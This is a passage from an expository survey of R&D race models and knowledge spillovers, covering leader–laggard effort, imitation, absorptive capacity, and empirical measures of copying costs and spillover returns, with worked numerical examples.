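The argument fails if the late starter can overtake the leader. This can happen through luck, when research has an intermediate step that either firm might complete first, or through secrecy. For secrecy, Fudenberg and colleagues consider firms that learn of each other's progress one period late and can advance by one unit of knowledge, or by two at more than twice the cost.

Suppose the prize is 10 million, and a period of research costs 0.4 million at the slow pace and 1 million at the fast one. The leader needs one more unit of knowledge and the laggard two. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more knowledge wins, and equal firms have an even chance. If the leader were certain to go slowly, the laggard would go fast to force a tie. If the leader were certain to go fast, the laggard would quit, and the leader would then have no need to go fast. In equilibrium,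 both firms therefore choose randomly. The leader goes fast 80% of the time, and the laggard goes fast 12% of the time and otherwise quits. A laggard two or more units behind always quits. When firms learn of each other's progress sooner, laggards give up at smaller gaps, and in the limit any lead is again decisive.

### Two steps to the finish

Most races probably lie between these extremes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) splits the research into two equally difficult steps that each firm must complete in order. Success at each step is random, as in the memoryless race, but a firm that has finished the first step is ahead of one that hasn't.

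In one model of these races, the leader provably always does more research than the laggard, and both speed up if the laggard draws level. What happens when one firm first takes the lead depends on the details of the model. In simulations, the leader usually sped up and the laggard always slowed down or quit.

A laggard quits only if staying active has a fixed cost. With such a cost, it leaves if the value of drawing level is less than the lowest average cost of a success. Two level firms share the prize and both spend on research, so drawing level is worth less than half the prize. It can therefore make sense for a firm to enter the race and leave after falling behind.

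### Adding leaks to the two-step race

Grossman and Shapiro's race has no knowledge spillovers, but they are easy to add. In this invented example, the prize, costs and interest rate are the same as before. A laggard one step behind draws level at the rate y + h, where y is its own effort and h is the contribution of spillovers.

Let S be the value of a firm at the start, L the value of leading by one step, and B the value of being one step behind. If both firms have one step left, they are in the memoryless race above, so each position is worth D = 0.304. The other values satisfy

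- Leader: 0.1L = −x²/2 + x(1 − L) − (y + h)(L − D)
- Laggard: 0.1B = −y²/2 + (y + h)(D − B) − xB
- Start: 0.1S = −z²/2 + z(L − S) − z(S − B)

The efforts are x = 1 − L for the leader, y = D − B for the laggard and z = L − S for each firm at the start.

| h | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Laggard's total rate | Effort when level at the start | Value of leading (L) | Leader's chance of winning |
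|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.469 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.531 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.487 | 0.224 | 0.324 | 0.326 | 0.513 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.511 | 0.194 | 0.444 | 0.296 | 0.489 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.542 | 0.160 | 0.660 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 73% |

Leaks make the laggard and the firms at the start do less research, much as in the perpetual races, but they make the leader do more. The leader's effort equals the prize, which is fixed at 1, minus the value of leading. Leaks lower the value of leading, so the leader gains more by finishing. In a perpetual race, the next step up is only another lead that leaks can erode, so leaks reduce the gain from reaching it.

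When h rises from 0 to 0.5, B rises from 0.055 to 0.144 while D stays the same, so the laggard gains less from drawing level. At the start, both firms try less hard because the difference between getting ahead and falling behind is smaller.

These changes have little net effect on the average length of the race, which is 3.1 years without leaks and 3.2 years at h = 0.5. Total expected research spending falls from 0.49 to 0.45, and each firm's value at the start rises from 0.180 to 0.198. Two identical firms would therefore both prefer a race with some leaks.

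As the leak rate h grows without limit, however, the laggard's effort falls to zero and the leader's rises towards 0.696, the effort of firms that are level with one step left. In this limit, whichever firm completes the first step completes it for both, so each would rather the other did the research. As a result, effort at the start drops to 0.113 and the race takes 5.1 years on average.

### Knowledge that makes a laggard work harder

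In Grossman and Shapiro's race, the laggard works less than the leader, and leaks reduce its effort further. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reaches the opposite ranking without any leaks. In his model, a firm's hazard rate of winning is

λu + γz^ψ

where u is its current research, z is its stock of knowledge from past research, and λ and γ measure how much each contributes. The stock loses value over time, for instance because people leave. Setting γ to zero gives the memoryless race.

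A firm with a large stock of knowledge may win soon whatever it does today, so it can do less research. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. Because of it, the laggard does more research than the leader when each unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the hazard rate (ψ = 1). In one example, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock that firms hold in the long run, and the laggard starts with nothing. The laggard does more research throughout and the gap closes, but the leader remains more likely to win. The laggard wins 14% of the races that end almost immediately and 28% of all races.

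The equations have no exact solution, so Doraszelski solved them numerically for 1,458 combinations of parameters. He set aside the 3% in which the errors were too large, and fewer than 1% that contradicted his results, which he attributed to numerical problems. In the remaining cases with constant returns to knowledge (ψ = 1), the laggard always did more research than the leader. With increasing returns (ψ = 2), the laggard did more at every gap in only 13% of combinations, because a laggard with little knowledge has less reason to add to it.

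Doraszelski's result differs from Grossman and Shapiro's partly because a laggard can achieve more with one success in his model. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, it can only draw level with the leader. In Doraszelski's, it might win outright at any moment, unless current research has no direct effect, and it gains more from winning than the leader does because its present position is worse. His result also requires that past research can win the race without current research. He notes that the leader would have more reason to do research if old knowledge were useful only in combination with new research.

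Doraszelski cites two studies that fit his ranking. Khanna (1995) found that makers of high-end computers tried to catch up after falling behind the technological frontier, and Lerner (1997) found that disk drive makers trailing the industry leader were more likely to innovate. Neither study establishes the cause, and trailing firms may also innovate more often because they learn from leaders, a spillover that Doraszelski's model leaves out.

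Laboratory experiments can control what the players know. In Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), 94 people played 470 two-player races. The first player to reach 16 points won a prize worth 20. In each round a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 or two for 0.8. If both players bought points, each received one extra point as a spillover.

Players bought about 1.7 points a round when level, 1.5 when ahead and 0.9 when behind. Those who started ahead won about 95% of the time. The ranking of purchases is closer to that in Grossman and Shapiro's race than to that in Doraszelski's. The theory predicts that a player two or more points behind will buy nothing, but laggards did not give up that readily. Kassab and Xie describe an earlier experiment by Zizzo (2002), which found that leaders did not invest more than laggards.

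Kassab and Xie also found that players bought more after a round with a spillover. This is weak evidence that spillovers encourage research, because a spillover occurred only if both players had just bought points. The pairs who got spillovers may have been the ones already investing, and there were no races without spillovers for comparison. Each spillover also gave an extra point to both the leader and the laggard, so the gap between them didn't change.

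### Copying after the win

A leak after the race ends cannot change who won, but it can give the loser part of the prize. In the memoryless race, copying could split the prize between the winner and the loser.

| Winner's share | Loser's share | Effort of each firm | Average years to discovery | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.696 | 0.7 | 0.304 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.451 | 1.1 | 0.349 |
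| 60% | 40% | 0.236 | 2.1 | 0.364 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.152 | 3.3 | 0.348 |

Effort falls because the winner gets less and the loser gets more. The total prize in the table is fixed at 1, but a copier usually competes with the winner and drives prices down, which would reduce effort further.

Firms that coordinated would each choose a research effort of 0.270 however the prize was split. Competing firms do more than this when the loser's share is below the value of still being in the race, about 0.365 here, because a rival's success would leave them worse off and each hurries to prevent it. When the loser's share is above that value, they do less, because each would benefit from the other's success and would rather let the other do the research. Doraszelski finds the same change in his model and describes it as a move from a preemption game to a waiting game.

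Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, show that many standard results about research may not hold when the loser of the race can benefit from the discovery. In their model, industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but they develop major ones only if imitation is difficult.

Reinganum considers the extreme case in which an imitator earns as much as the innovator, immediately and at no cost. Even then, firms do research rather than just wait to imitate, because their rivals might not succeed before the deadline. If patents protect the winner perfectly, more rivals make each firm work harder, but when imitators earn a reward, more rivals can make each firm work less.

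A similar delay appears when firms choose when to try out an idea. In *Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation* (2011), if all firms follow the same strategy, they always delay experimenting and do not all start at the same time. The protection needed to prevent waiting depends on the market. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues (2019) find that firms wait for each other when demand grows fast and fluctuates a lot, and that the law should then keep the cost of imitation above a certain minimum. When demand grows more slowly and steadily, and firms have more incentive to imitate than is good for society, the law should make imitation costly enough that firms race to be first.

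### Giving knowledge away on purpose

A leader can also choose to let its rival catch up. In the two-step race without leaks, the leader loses 0.227 if the laggard draws level, and the laggard gains 0.249, so both would benefit if the leader sold its halfway result for, say, 0.24. The gain exceeds the loss because two laboratories working on the last step finish sooner, and the laggard no longer has to repeat the first.

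Grossman and Shapiro find that such a licence becomes more attractive as the interest rate rises, because speed matters more. The drawback is that level firms compete harder. In their example, this cancels the gain at an interest rate of 5%, so no price would suit both firms. Leaks also lower the price, since the laggard might soon get the knowledge for free. With h = 0.5 and a 10% interest rate, the laggard would pay at most 0.160.

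*Strategic Spillovers in Patent Races* (De Fraja, 1993) showed that a firm in a race may gain by passing on knowledge without payment. For example, suppose that the winner of the two-step race gets 60% of the prize and the loser 40%, and that knowledge does not leak during the race. Leading by one step is then worth 0.343, being one step behind 0.295, and being level with one step left 0.364. If the leader publishes its halfway result, the firms become level and both gain. The leader gains because the rival's help in finishing is worth more to it than staying ahead. With an 80/20 split, the leader would lose about 0.10 by publishing.

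A laggard may publish for a different reason. A patent office grants patents only for inventions that are new compared with what is already public, so a laggard with little hope of winning can disclose what it knows to narrow or block the leader's patent. Disclosure also helps the leader's research, so it makes sense only if the damage to the patent outweighs that help.

A firm that discloses an innovation also reveals how strong a competitor it is. Jansen studies firms that compete in a product market after one of them has found a cheaper way to produce. If the innovator reveals the improvement, its rival learns that it faces an efficient competitor and has reason to produce less. But the rival can also use part of what it has learned to cut its own costs, which gives it reason to produce more. Whether the innovator gains from disclosure depends on the size of this knowledge spillover.

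In *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2023), several people share a technology and divide their time between using it and improving it. A small improvement makes using the technology more rewarding, so everyone does less research, and all of them can end up worse off. Allowing them to discard small improvements increases both their effort and their payoffs.

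## When the laggard must invest to learn

In most of the races so far, knowledge reaches the laggard for free, at a rate h that does not depend on what either firm is doing now. Both assumptions are doubtful, because a firm often can't use someone else's discovery without a laboratory of its own, and a rival that does no research has little new knowledge to leak.

### Spillovers from a rival's current research

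Michael Spence pointed out in 1984 that knowledge leaks weaken a firm's reason to do research, because the research also helps its rivals. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), d'Aspremont and Jacquemin used a model of two firms to ask whether the firms would do more research if they planned it together.

The model has no leader or laggard, and the firms compete only once. They choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. The market price is a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Each firm starts with a unit cost of A. Firm 1's research cuts its own unit cost by x₁ and its rival's by s·x₁, where s is the share that leaks. Here x is the size of a cost cut, not a hazard rate. Research costs γx²/2, so γ plays the same role as β in the races.

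Once research is done, firm 1 produces

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − s)x₁ + (2s − 1)x₂] / 3b

and earns bq₁² − γx₁²/2. The term 2s − 1 combines two effects of the rival's research, which lowers firm 1's cost but also makes the rival a tougher competitor. Suppose b = 1 and a firm cuts its own cost by another 3. If s is 0.25, the firm sells 1.75 more units and its rival sells 0.5 fewer. If s is 0.75, the firm sells 1.25 more and its rival also sells 0.5 more. At s = 0.5 the rival's sales don't change.

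A firm that plans its research alone counts only the effect on itself. It sets the marginal gain, 2(2 − s)q₁/3, equal to the marginal cost, γx₁. When both firms do this, each chooses

x = (a − A)(2 − s) / [4.5bγ − (2 − s)(1 + s)]

Firms that plan research together, but still compete for customers, also count the effect on the partner. The factor 2 − s becomes (2 − s) + (2s − 1), or 1 + s, and each firm chooses

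x = (a − A)(1 + s) / [4.5bγ − (1 + s)²]

Cooperation therefore raises research only if 1 + s is larger than 2 − s, that is, if s exceeds one half. The table uses a = 100, A = 50, b = 1 and γ = 4.

| Share that leaks (s) | Research, planned separately | Research, planned together | Unit cost, planned separately | Unit cost, planned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 2.94 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
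| 0.25 | 5.53 | 3.80 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.76 | 4.76 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| 0.75 | 3.95 | 5.86 | 43.1 | 39.7 |
| 1 | 3.13 | 7.14 | 43.8 | 35.7 |

Without knowledge spillovers, firms that plan separately do more than twice as much research as partners that plan together, because part of each firm's reward is winning its rival's customers, which gains partners nothing. When all knowledge spills over, separate planners do less than half as much research as partners, because each ignores the help it gives its rival.

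As in the one-step race, separate planners do less research as s rises, but progress at first speeds up because each firm's research has a larger effect. In this model the total cost cut is always largest at s = 0.5, because it depends on s only through the product (2 − s)(1 + s).

The one-half threshold assumes that an agreement to cooperate leaves s unchanged. In a 1990 erratum to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin note that s is higher among partners than among rivals and reaches 1 if partners share everything, as in an integrated laboratory. Such partners would choose 7.14 in the example, more than firms that plan separately choose at any s. This ranking holds for any costs and demand that satisfy the model's conditions, so full sharing removes the threshold.

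Firms that cooperate in research still do far less research and produce far less than would be best for society. At s = 0.75, they choose research of 5.86 and produce 40 units in total, while the social optimum is research of 17.7 and 81 units. If they also fixed prices together, they would raise research to 6.76 because they would keep more of its benefits, but they would produce only 31 units, fewer than firms that don't cooperate at all.

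The theory therefore favours joint research without joint pricing, which may be hard to arrange. Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2024), in *Research Joint Ventures*, cite empirical studies in which joint ventures between competitors made collusion more likely. Their own model gives a reason for joint research that doesn't depend on spillovers. Firms choose which projects to fund, and only one project will work. Partners avoid funding the same project twice and can spend the savings on others. This raises the chance of success when product competition is weak or borrowing is expensive enough, and the venture can still spend less than the two firms would separately.

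### Knowledge that only a laboratory can use

In these models, a firm can benefit from its rival's research without doing any of its own. But even after Britain gave the United States the plans for its jet engine during the Second World War, redrawing them to fit American practice took ten months. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argue that firms do research partly so they can learn from others. A firm's absorptive capacity is its ability to use outside knowledge, which it builds through its own research.

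In Cohen and Levinthal's theory, a firm can use only a fraction of the knowledge that leaks to it, and the fraction rises with its own research. Leaks therefore make the firm's own research more productive, since each experiment also helps it understand its rivals' results. The free catch-up rate leaves out this effect. Cohen and Levinthal show that spillovers within an industry may therefore increase its total research.

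The one-step race shows when this happens. Suppose a laggard that does no research learns nothing, and that its catch-up rate is

x(1 + m)

instead of x + h, where m measures how much the leader's knowledge adds to each unit of the laggard's effort. The effort rule becomes

x = (1 + m)(V₀ − V₋₁)/β

A higher m raises the first factor but, like free leaks, reduces the gain from catching up, V₀ − V₋₁. The table gives the solution to the race with the same costs and profits as before, so a leader earns 3 million a year, a level firm 1 million and a laggard nothing. The last column repeats the calculation for a price war, in which level firms also earn nothing.

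| m | Laggard's effort | Total catch-up rate | Level effort | Laggard's effort in a price war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.172 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.233 | 0.081 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.126 | 0.377 | 0.051 | 0.072 |

In this model, free leaks of h = 0.15 cut the laggard's effort by half, to 0.048. When the laggard must do research to learn, its effort instead rises with m, even at m = 1 and m = 2, where it catches up faster than with the free leaks. Level firms still cut their research, because a lead is short however the laggard closes it.

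In the price war, the laggard's effort falls as m rises. Drawing level with the leader brings no profit, so the laggard does research only for the chance of leading later, and a higher m makes that chance less valuable. Spillovers raise the laggard's effort when drawing level is profitable in itself.

The laggard's need to invest also depends on how hard the knowledge is to use. If a rival can copy a product by looking at it, the spillover acts like h, and the laggard can wait for it. A realistic catch-up rate is probably x(1 + m) + h, where the first part depends on the laggard's own effort x and the second does not. The laggard's effort depends on which part is larger.

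The laggard may also be too far behind to learn much from the leader. The rule x(1 + m) assumes that a firm learns as much about its rival's work from its first experiment as from its hundredth, which can't be right if a laboratory needs some minimum expertise to understand the frontier at all. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, point out that when absorptive capacity is low enough, extra outside knowledge may give a firm or country no more reason to build that capacity. Learning today also makes learning tomorrow easier, so small differences can grow. Aghion and Jaravel suggest that countries might end up in two groups, one near the frontier and one that never reaches it. In the model with a free h, by contrast, every laggard eventually catches up.

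### Tests of absorptive capacity

Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory with regressions based on a survey of research managers in American industry. Two things usually explain why some industries do more research than others: how well firms can keep the profits from their inventions and how many promising ideas are available. The regressions confirmed that the influence of both depends on how firms learn. This supports the mechanism but doesn't show that leaks increase research overall, which is only a possibility in the theory.

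*Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* (Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen, 2000), the best-known later test, measures learning more directly. It covers up to 13 manufacturing industries in 12 rich countries between 1970 and 1992. For each industry and year, it calculates total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital, and treats the country with the highest figure as the frontier. It then tests whether countries further behind grew faster, and whether research sped up their catch-up.

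Write G for the gap, measured as the logarithm of the frontier's productivity divided by the country's own, and R for research spending as a share of the industry's value added. Their preferred estimate for a country behind the frontier is

productivity growth = 0.122 × frontier growth + 0.068G + 0.418R + 1.022(R × G)

plus a constant for each industry in each country and an adjustment for each year. The standard errors of the four coefficients are 0.030, 0.016, 0.179 and 0.344, so all four are statistically significant. The term 0.418R is the ordinary effect of research on productivity. The last term is absorptive capacity, the extra growth that the same research brings to a country with more to learn.

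Grouping the two terms that contain G gives a catch-up rate of the kind that Nelson and Phelps proposed:

h = 0.068 + 1.022R

An industry that did no research would close about 7% of its gap each year, while one that spent 5% of its value added on research would close about 12%. By this estimate, research accounts for over 40% of the second industry's catch-up speed, before counting any innovations of its own.

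The remaining 7% may not be free either. When Griffith and colleagues added the share of the population with higher education, and let it also affect the speed of catch-up, this constant fell from 0.068 to 0.023 (standard error 0.021) and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Imports from the frontier country had only a weak effect on catch-up. Much of what looks like free spillover between countries could therefore be the return on earlier spending on schools and universities.

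Research raises productivity growth much more in countries far from the frontier. In estimates that include education, raising research spending by one percentage point of value added increases yearly productivity growth by about 0.42 points in the United States, which was usually at the frontier. The figure is 0.81 in Britain and 0.95 in Finland, where manufacturing productivity averaged about half the frontier level. Griffith and colleagues conclude that studies using only American data underestimate what research is worth to the world.

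Errors in the data could look like catching up. If the figures understate an industry's productivity one year, the industry seems far behind and then seems to grow quickly once the error disappears. Griffith and colleagues checked for this, in the version of their model without research, by using the previous year's gap to predict the current one. The estimated catch-up speed rose slightly, from 0.081 to 0.095, whereas it should have fallen if such errors had inflated it. They also had to assume that industries do not raise research in anticipation of faster growth, which is harder to check. The 2004 journal version also finds that research matters for both innovation and catch-up.

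These results show that research helps laggards learn, but not that laggards do more research because there is more to learn. Average spending suggests that they don't. Manufacturers spent 7.9% of value added on research in the United States, 3.1% in Finland and 2.0% in Italy. Griffith and colleagues argue that countries behind the frontier don't invest more, despite the high returns to research there, because firms respond only to their own share of the return. They add that weak financial markets or poor policy may also hold firms back.

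### When copying is a business of its own

In these models, a laggard that pays to learn does one kind of research, which both creates and absorbs knowledge. *Innovation, Imitation and Economic Growth* (Segerstrom, 1990) separates the two, with firms paying either to invent a better product or to copy the best existing one, which is cheaper. Segerstrom published the model in 1991, and it led to the surprising claim that subsidising copying can speed up innovation.

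An industry in the model alternates between two states. After an innovation, one firm has the best product and earns the full profit, while outsiders try to copy it at a hazard rate C. Once someone succeeds, the two leaders collude and split the profit equally. Nobody wants to be the third to share it, so outsiders now try to invent a better product, at a hazard rate I. Whoever succeeds replaces both leaders. Growth is

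g = ln λ / (1/I + 1/C)

where λ is the size of an improvement. This has the same form as growth in the one-step race, with copying in the role of the laggard's catch-up rate. A faster C helps growth because more industries are then in the state where firms innovate.

Anyone may innovate or copy, and research has constant returns, so doubling the spending doubles the hazard rate of success. Firms therefore enter until the expected reward equals the cost. Suppose an industry's profit is 10 million a year and the interest rate is 5%. A copier earns 5 million a year until the next innovation, so its position is worth 5/(0.05 + I) million, where I is the annual hazard rate of innovation. If success at copying costs 20 million on average, I must be 0.2. An innovator earns 10 million a year until someone copies it, and then its position is worth 20 million. Its reward is therefore (10 + 20C)/(0.05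 + C) million, where C is the annual hazard rate of copying. If success at innovating costs 80 million on average, C must be 0.1.

Now suppose a subsidy cuts the cost of copying to 18 million. Copying would then pay more than it costs unless its reward also fell to 18 million. For the reward to fall, innovation must end the copier's profits sooner, so I rises from 0.2 to 0.228. Innovators now expect to earn less after they are copied, so they enter only if copying takes longer, and C falls from 0.1 to 0.097. The subsidy therefore reduces copying and increases innovation in the industries where each occurs, and growth rises by about 2%.

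The full model adds a limited supply of workers, and profits also change. Segerstrom proves that I and C still move in these directions, but growth can rise or fall. A subsidy of 1% of copying costs raises growth in one of his numerical cases and lowers it in another. A subsidy to innovation always raises growth in his model, but it makes households better off only if innovative effort is already high enough.

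Segerstrom later cast doubt on his own result. *R&D Subsidies and Economic Growth* (Davidson and Segerstrom, 1998) shows that when research has constant returns, the only equilibrium with both innovation and copying is unstable. The example suggests why. If copying happened to rise from 0.1 to 0.12, the reward for innovating would fall from 80 to about 73 million, and innovators would leave. With less innovation, copiers would keep their profits for longer, which would attract more copying and drive out more innovators. The economy would move away from the equilibrium, so comparing two such equilibria is a poor way to predict what a subsidy would do.

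Davidson and Segerstrom replace constant returns with decreasing returns, so each extra unit of research in an activity achieves less than the last. The race models also have decreasing returns, because their research cost is βx²/2. With decreasing returns, subsidies to innovation speed up growth and subsidies to copying slow it down. This result seems more believable for Segerstrom's kind of market, in which a copier gains a share of the profit but no advantage in making the next invention.

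The conclusion may differ where a firm must copy before it can innovate. *Innovation, Imitation, Growth, and Capital Market Imperfections* (Palokangas, 2005) models an outsider that has to copy the leader's product before competing to improve on it, much as a laggard has to draw level before it can lead. Firms must also fund research by selling shares, because they cannot borrow against ideas. In this model, a small subsidy to copying raises growth, provided that competition between two leaders does not push prices far below what a single leader would charge. If it does, the subsidy may not raise growth.

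## How fast and how far knowledge leaks between firms

Segerstrom and Palokangas treat copying as having its own cost. In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of that cost, which Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They picked large chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States more or less at random, then picked 48 of those firms' recent new products the same way. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm supplied detailed estimates of what copying would take.

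### The cost and time of copying

On average, a rival's copy of a product cost 65% as much as the original and took 70% as long. The cost covers everything the rival spent to bring its version to market, including research, prototypes, new equipment, starting production and marketing, and inventing around any patent. The time runs from the start of the rival's applied research to the day it began selling.

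These figures don't fit the free catch-up rate in x + h very well. If leaks alone were enough to catch up, copying would cost almost nothing, but these copiers saved only about a third of the cost. The form x(1 + m) from the last section seems closer, because it has the leader's knowledge making the laggard's own research more productive.

Copying times and costs also vary widely around the averages. For about half of the products, copying took either less than 40% as long as developing the original or longer. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as innovating. In many of these cases, years of work on related products had given the innovator know-how that patents do not disclose and rivals could not easily get.

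### What patents add

Mansfield and his co-workers asked the firms how much patents raised the cost of copying. The median increase for patented products was 11% overall, 30% for drugs, about 10% for chemicals, and about 7% for electronics and machinery. A rival can often work out what a drug contains quickly and cheaply, so without a patent there is little to stop it from copying the drug. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

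The effect of patents on copying varies widely between products, so a median can mislead. *R&D and Innovation* (Mansfield 1984) reports that patents raised the cost of copying by less than 20% for 23 of 33 products, but at least doubled it for six. Firms believed that patents had delayed the first copy by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years of launch.

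In Acemoglu and Akcigit's model, the government sets h by choosing how long patents last. These answers suggest that it can do so for drugs and a minority of other products, but has little power over the rest. But the answers are firms' guesses about what would have happened under a different law, and nobody can check them.

Mansfield also found that rivals were more likely to copy a product within four years if copying was cheap, even though an innovator who expects cheap copying may lower its price to keep rivals out. Industries where copying was easy were also less concentrated. This fits the composition effect, where leaks keep rivals closer together, but the data were limited and market concentration is only loosely related to the technology gap.

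### How soon rivals find out

In 1985, Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learn about a firm's work. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. If development takes three years, rivals therefore hear about a project well before it reaches the market. A copier then spends most of its time turning what it knows into a product it can sell.

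Knowledge appears to spread more slowly when measured by citations. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) measures the most common delay before one organisation's scientific papers cite another's. Between firms, the delay was 3.3 years. The same method gave 4.8 years for technology. Citations come later than Mansfield's leaks partly because the second firm has to use an idea in its own work, and write that work up, before it can cite the source.

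Full adoption takes even longer. Mansfield reports that after a major new technique was first used commercially in coal, steel, railways or brewing, it generally took more than ten years for all the large American firms in that industry to start using it.

| Event | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Rivals know how a new product or process works | about 1 year |
| Rivals know of a decision to develop something | 12–18 months |
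| Another firm's papers cite a firm's science | 3.3 years |
| The same measure for technology | 4.8 years |
| A rival sells a copy of a successful patented product | within 4 years in 60% of cases |
| All large firms in an industry use a major new technique | usually more than 10 years |

All six rows describe knowledge moving between firms, but the times differ by a factor of ten. The catch-up rate in a race model depends on when the laggard's technology improves, so the first two rows are probably the least relevant.

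If secrets last only about a year, firms must protect their profits in some other way. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked about 650 research managers in 130 lines of business which methods worked. For new products, the managers rated a head start, rapid learning from production, and sales and service above patents. For new production processes, they also rated secrecy above patents, which makes sense because customers can take a product apart but don't see the factory. A head start protects profits even when knowledge leaks, as long as the leader has a newer innovation by the time rivals copy the old one. In a race model, this protection would appear in the leader's effort, and h could still be high.

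Measurements for AI are unusually recent because anyone can run the same tests on each released model. Epoch AI, a research institute, compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and measures the lag from the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. On cybersecurity tasks the lag was six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted a lag of 93 days in early December. Between countries, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, close to the six months that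 Gan assumed. These lags are raw leads, as in Gan's model, so they don't show how long the follower would need to draw level. A follower that learned nothing from the leader and started four months later would show the same lag. Companies also don't release some of their strongest models, so the true lag may be longer.

### Spillovers across many firms

Copying studies follow single products. Another method looks for traces of one firm's research in the results of others, and it needs a way to decide who could have learned from whom. In 1986 Adam Jaffe proposed using patents for this. Each patent belongs to a technology class, and the shares of a firm's patents in each class describe what kind of research it does. If Tᵢ and Tⱼ are the lists of shares for two firms, their closeness is

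closeness = Σ TᵢTⱼ / √(Σ Tᵢ² × Σ Tⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all classes. It is 1 if the firms divide their patents identically and 0 if they have no class in common.

Suppose firm A has half its patents in batteries and half in motors, firm B has all its patents in batteries, and firm C has half in motors and half in glass. A's closeness is 0.707 to B and 0.5 to C. A firm's research stock is its accumulated research spending, and its spillover pool is the sum of every other firm's research stock, each multiplied by that firm's closeness to it. If B has a stock of 200 million and C has 100 million, A's pool is 0.707 × 200 + 0.5 × 100, or about 191 million.

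Jaffe found that firms got more patents per dollar of their own research when their neighbours in technology did more research, and that firms with large research programmes gained the most. Firms that did little research had lower profits and market values when their neighbours did a lot. Absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use outside knowledge, would explain why firms with large programmes gained the most. The lower profits and market values look more like business stealing, but Jaffe's measure alone could not separate the two effects.

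*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) added the measure of product-market closeness described in the first section, which applies the same formula to the shares of a firm's sales in each industry. A maker of car batteries and a maker of phone batteries may do similar research without competing for customers, while makers of electric and petrol cars compete but do rather different research. Pairs like these help separate the effect of knowledge spillovers from that of product market rivalry. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) applies the method to 1,985 American firms, up from 705, and moves the end of the data from 2001 to 2015. In this larger sample, the two spillover pools have a correlation of only 0.43.

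Research and sales can also rise together across firms without any leaks. If demand for batteries booms, for example, every battery firm does more research and sells more. Both studies therefore use changes in research tax credits, which American states set at different levels and change at different times. A firm whose laboratories are in a state that raises its credit does more research for a reason that has little to do with battery demand. The studies use the addresses of inventors on patents to locate the laboratories, then examine what happened to other firms close to the ones whose research had become cheaper.

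The table shows the effect of a 10% rise in each pool, calculated from the estimates of Lucking and colleagues. The tax columns use only the variation in research that tax rules explain.

| Change in the firm's | Firms close in technology, all data | Firms close in technology, tax only | Product rivals, all data | Product rivals, tax only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | +3.1% | +1.0% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
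| Patents, weighted by citations | +2.7% | +2.6% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| Sales from the same labour and capital | +2.3% | +2.8% | −0.1% | −0.1% |

The effect on sales, the closest measure of a knowledge spillover, holds up when the estimate uses only changes in research caused by tax changes. The effect on market value shrinks by two thirds, so much of it probably came from investors' enthusiasm for whole fields of technology. Rivals' research lowers a firm's market value but has no detectable effect on its productivity, as expected from business stealing.

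Jaffe's formula allows for no spillovers between different patent classes, even between computer processing and computer input. An alternative measure, which treats two classes as close if the same firms often patent in both, raises the estimated effect of spillovers on market value by 60% and on sales by about 14%.

### Private and social returns

The private return to research is the extra output that another dollar of research brings to the firm that pays for it. The social return is the extra output it brings to everyone. Take a firm with a research stock of 100 million dollars and yearly sales of 234.5 million, the ratio for the median firm in the data. Another million raises its stock by 1%. Multiplying the estimated elasticities by sales gives three amounts:

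- The firm's own output rises by 0.015%, or 0.035 million a year.
- Other firms' output rises by 0.54 million in total because of what they learn.
- The firm takes sales worth about 0.10 million from its rivals.

The social return adds the first two. Business that moves from one firm to another cancels out for society, so it doesn't count. The private return adds the first and the third. The formulas are

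social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + ½ × 0.086) = 13.6%

where 0.231 is the elasticity for the technology pool, estimated without the product-market pool, and 0.086 is the size of the fall in market value caused by rivals' research. By these numbers, 94% of the social return goes to other firms, and about three quarters of the private return comes from taking their customers.

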